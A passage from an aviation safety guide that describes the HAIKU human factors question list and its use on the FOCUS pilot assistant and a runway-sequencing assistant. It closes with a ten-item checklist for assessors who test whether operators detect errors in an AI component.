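Much of this preparation consists of asking the right questions early. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) lists 165 such questions in eight areas, from the design process to training and staffing. It was produced by HAIKU, a European research project on cooperation between people and AI in aviation. Of the 165 questions, 51 overlap with EASA's requirements, and 13 concern errors and failures. They are written as questions because they are meant to help design teams rather than to certify their products.

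Several of the published examples apply directly to the runway.

| HAIKU question, shortened | What the airport could show |
|---|---|
| Have users seen examples of wrong AI output in simulator training? | Training records that include the tyre on wet asphalt |
| Are there enough displays that do not depend on the AI for users to verify a situation? | A camera picture and a radar return that reach the screen without passing through the AI component |
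| Could the AI interfere with existing alerts? | Results of the rainstorm session, with all alarms active |
| Does the AI tell users when it detects a change to degraded operation? | The "unknown" display, and a test of whether operators understand it |

In December 2023 the project applied the list to FOCUS, an assistant for a pilot flying alone. FOCUS uses physiological sensors to detect when a sudden event, such as a lightning strike, startles the pilot. It then compares where the pilot is looking with where they should be looking, and highlights the instrument that needs attention. Commercial pilots had just flown with it in a simulator at ENAC, the French civil aviation university.

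The review took one day. The team answered each question with yes, no, not applicable or still to be decided, and gave a reason. The review raised 27 issues for the designers, including whether the assistant's highlighting could interfere with other alerts in an emergency, and how the display shows whether the assistant is on. The designers also added spoken guidance after pilots suggested it.

The team answered yes to the question of whether people can detect the AI's errors and intervene. Pilots had noticed when the assistant failed to switch itself off, and could switch it off by hand. That is encouraging, but a highlight that stays on too long is a fairly visible error. The result does not show whether a pilot would notice FOCUS highlighting the wrong instrument, and the published account does not give the share of pilots who noticed the failure to switch off.

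An earlier version with 160 questions shows why an assessor has to read the reasons as well as the answers. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, applied this version to an assistant that suggests to tower controllers the order in which aircraft should use a runway. One question was whether users can tell when a situation that caused an alert is over. The team answered yes, because arrows appear when the order changes, but added that some participants had missed the arrows in the first trial.

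The team also went through the assistant's work step by step and asked what could go wrong at each point. It found that if the connection to the display failed, the controller would not learn that the order had changed, and that a controller who takes over in the middle of a change needs a short briefing. Kirwan and colleagues report that each analysis typically takes one to five days. That is short enough that it makes sense to do the analysis before the simulator test and use the doubtful answers to choose what to test.

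### A checklist for an assessor

1. Did the test use the most harmful errors from the error table, including at least one that the monitor misses?
2. Did the team insert the errors at the input and run the same software that the operators will use?
3. Did each operator meet the first error without warning, late in a session with a normal workload?
4. Do the results count only first errors, and do they include the operators who never noticed?
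5. Did the team settle the number of operators and the permitted misses before the test?
6. Does the safety assessment use the lower bound, or only the share observed?
7. Did one scenario include every other alarm that the same cause would set off?
8. What happens if the operator does not respond, and who has tested that?
9. Has somebody triggered the alert on the installed system since its last update?
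10. Who looks for errors that raised no alert, and what finding would lead the airport to stop using the AI component?
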